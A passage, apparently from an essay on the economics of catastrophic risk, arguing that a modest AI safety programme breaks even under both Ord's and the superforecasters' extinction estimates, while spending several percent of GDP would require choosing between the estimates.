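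That reply is right, but it doesn't make the estimates any more accurate. How much accuracy matters depends on the decision. The AI safety part of Shulman and Thornley's programme would break even by removing 0.2 percent of the risk on Ord's estimate, or about 4 percent on the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100. Both targets are modest, so a government could approve that part without deciding which estimate is right.

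Spending several percent of GDP is different, because Jones's corrected formula supports it for a 5 percent risk but not for a 1 percent risk. The superforecasters' estimate is below 1 percent and the AI researchers' median is above 5 percent, so a government would have to decide which estimate to use.
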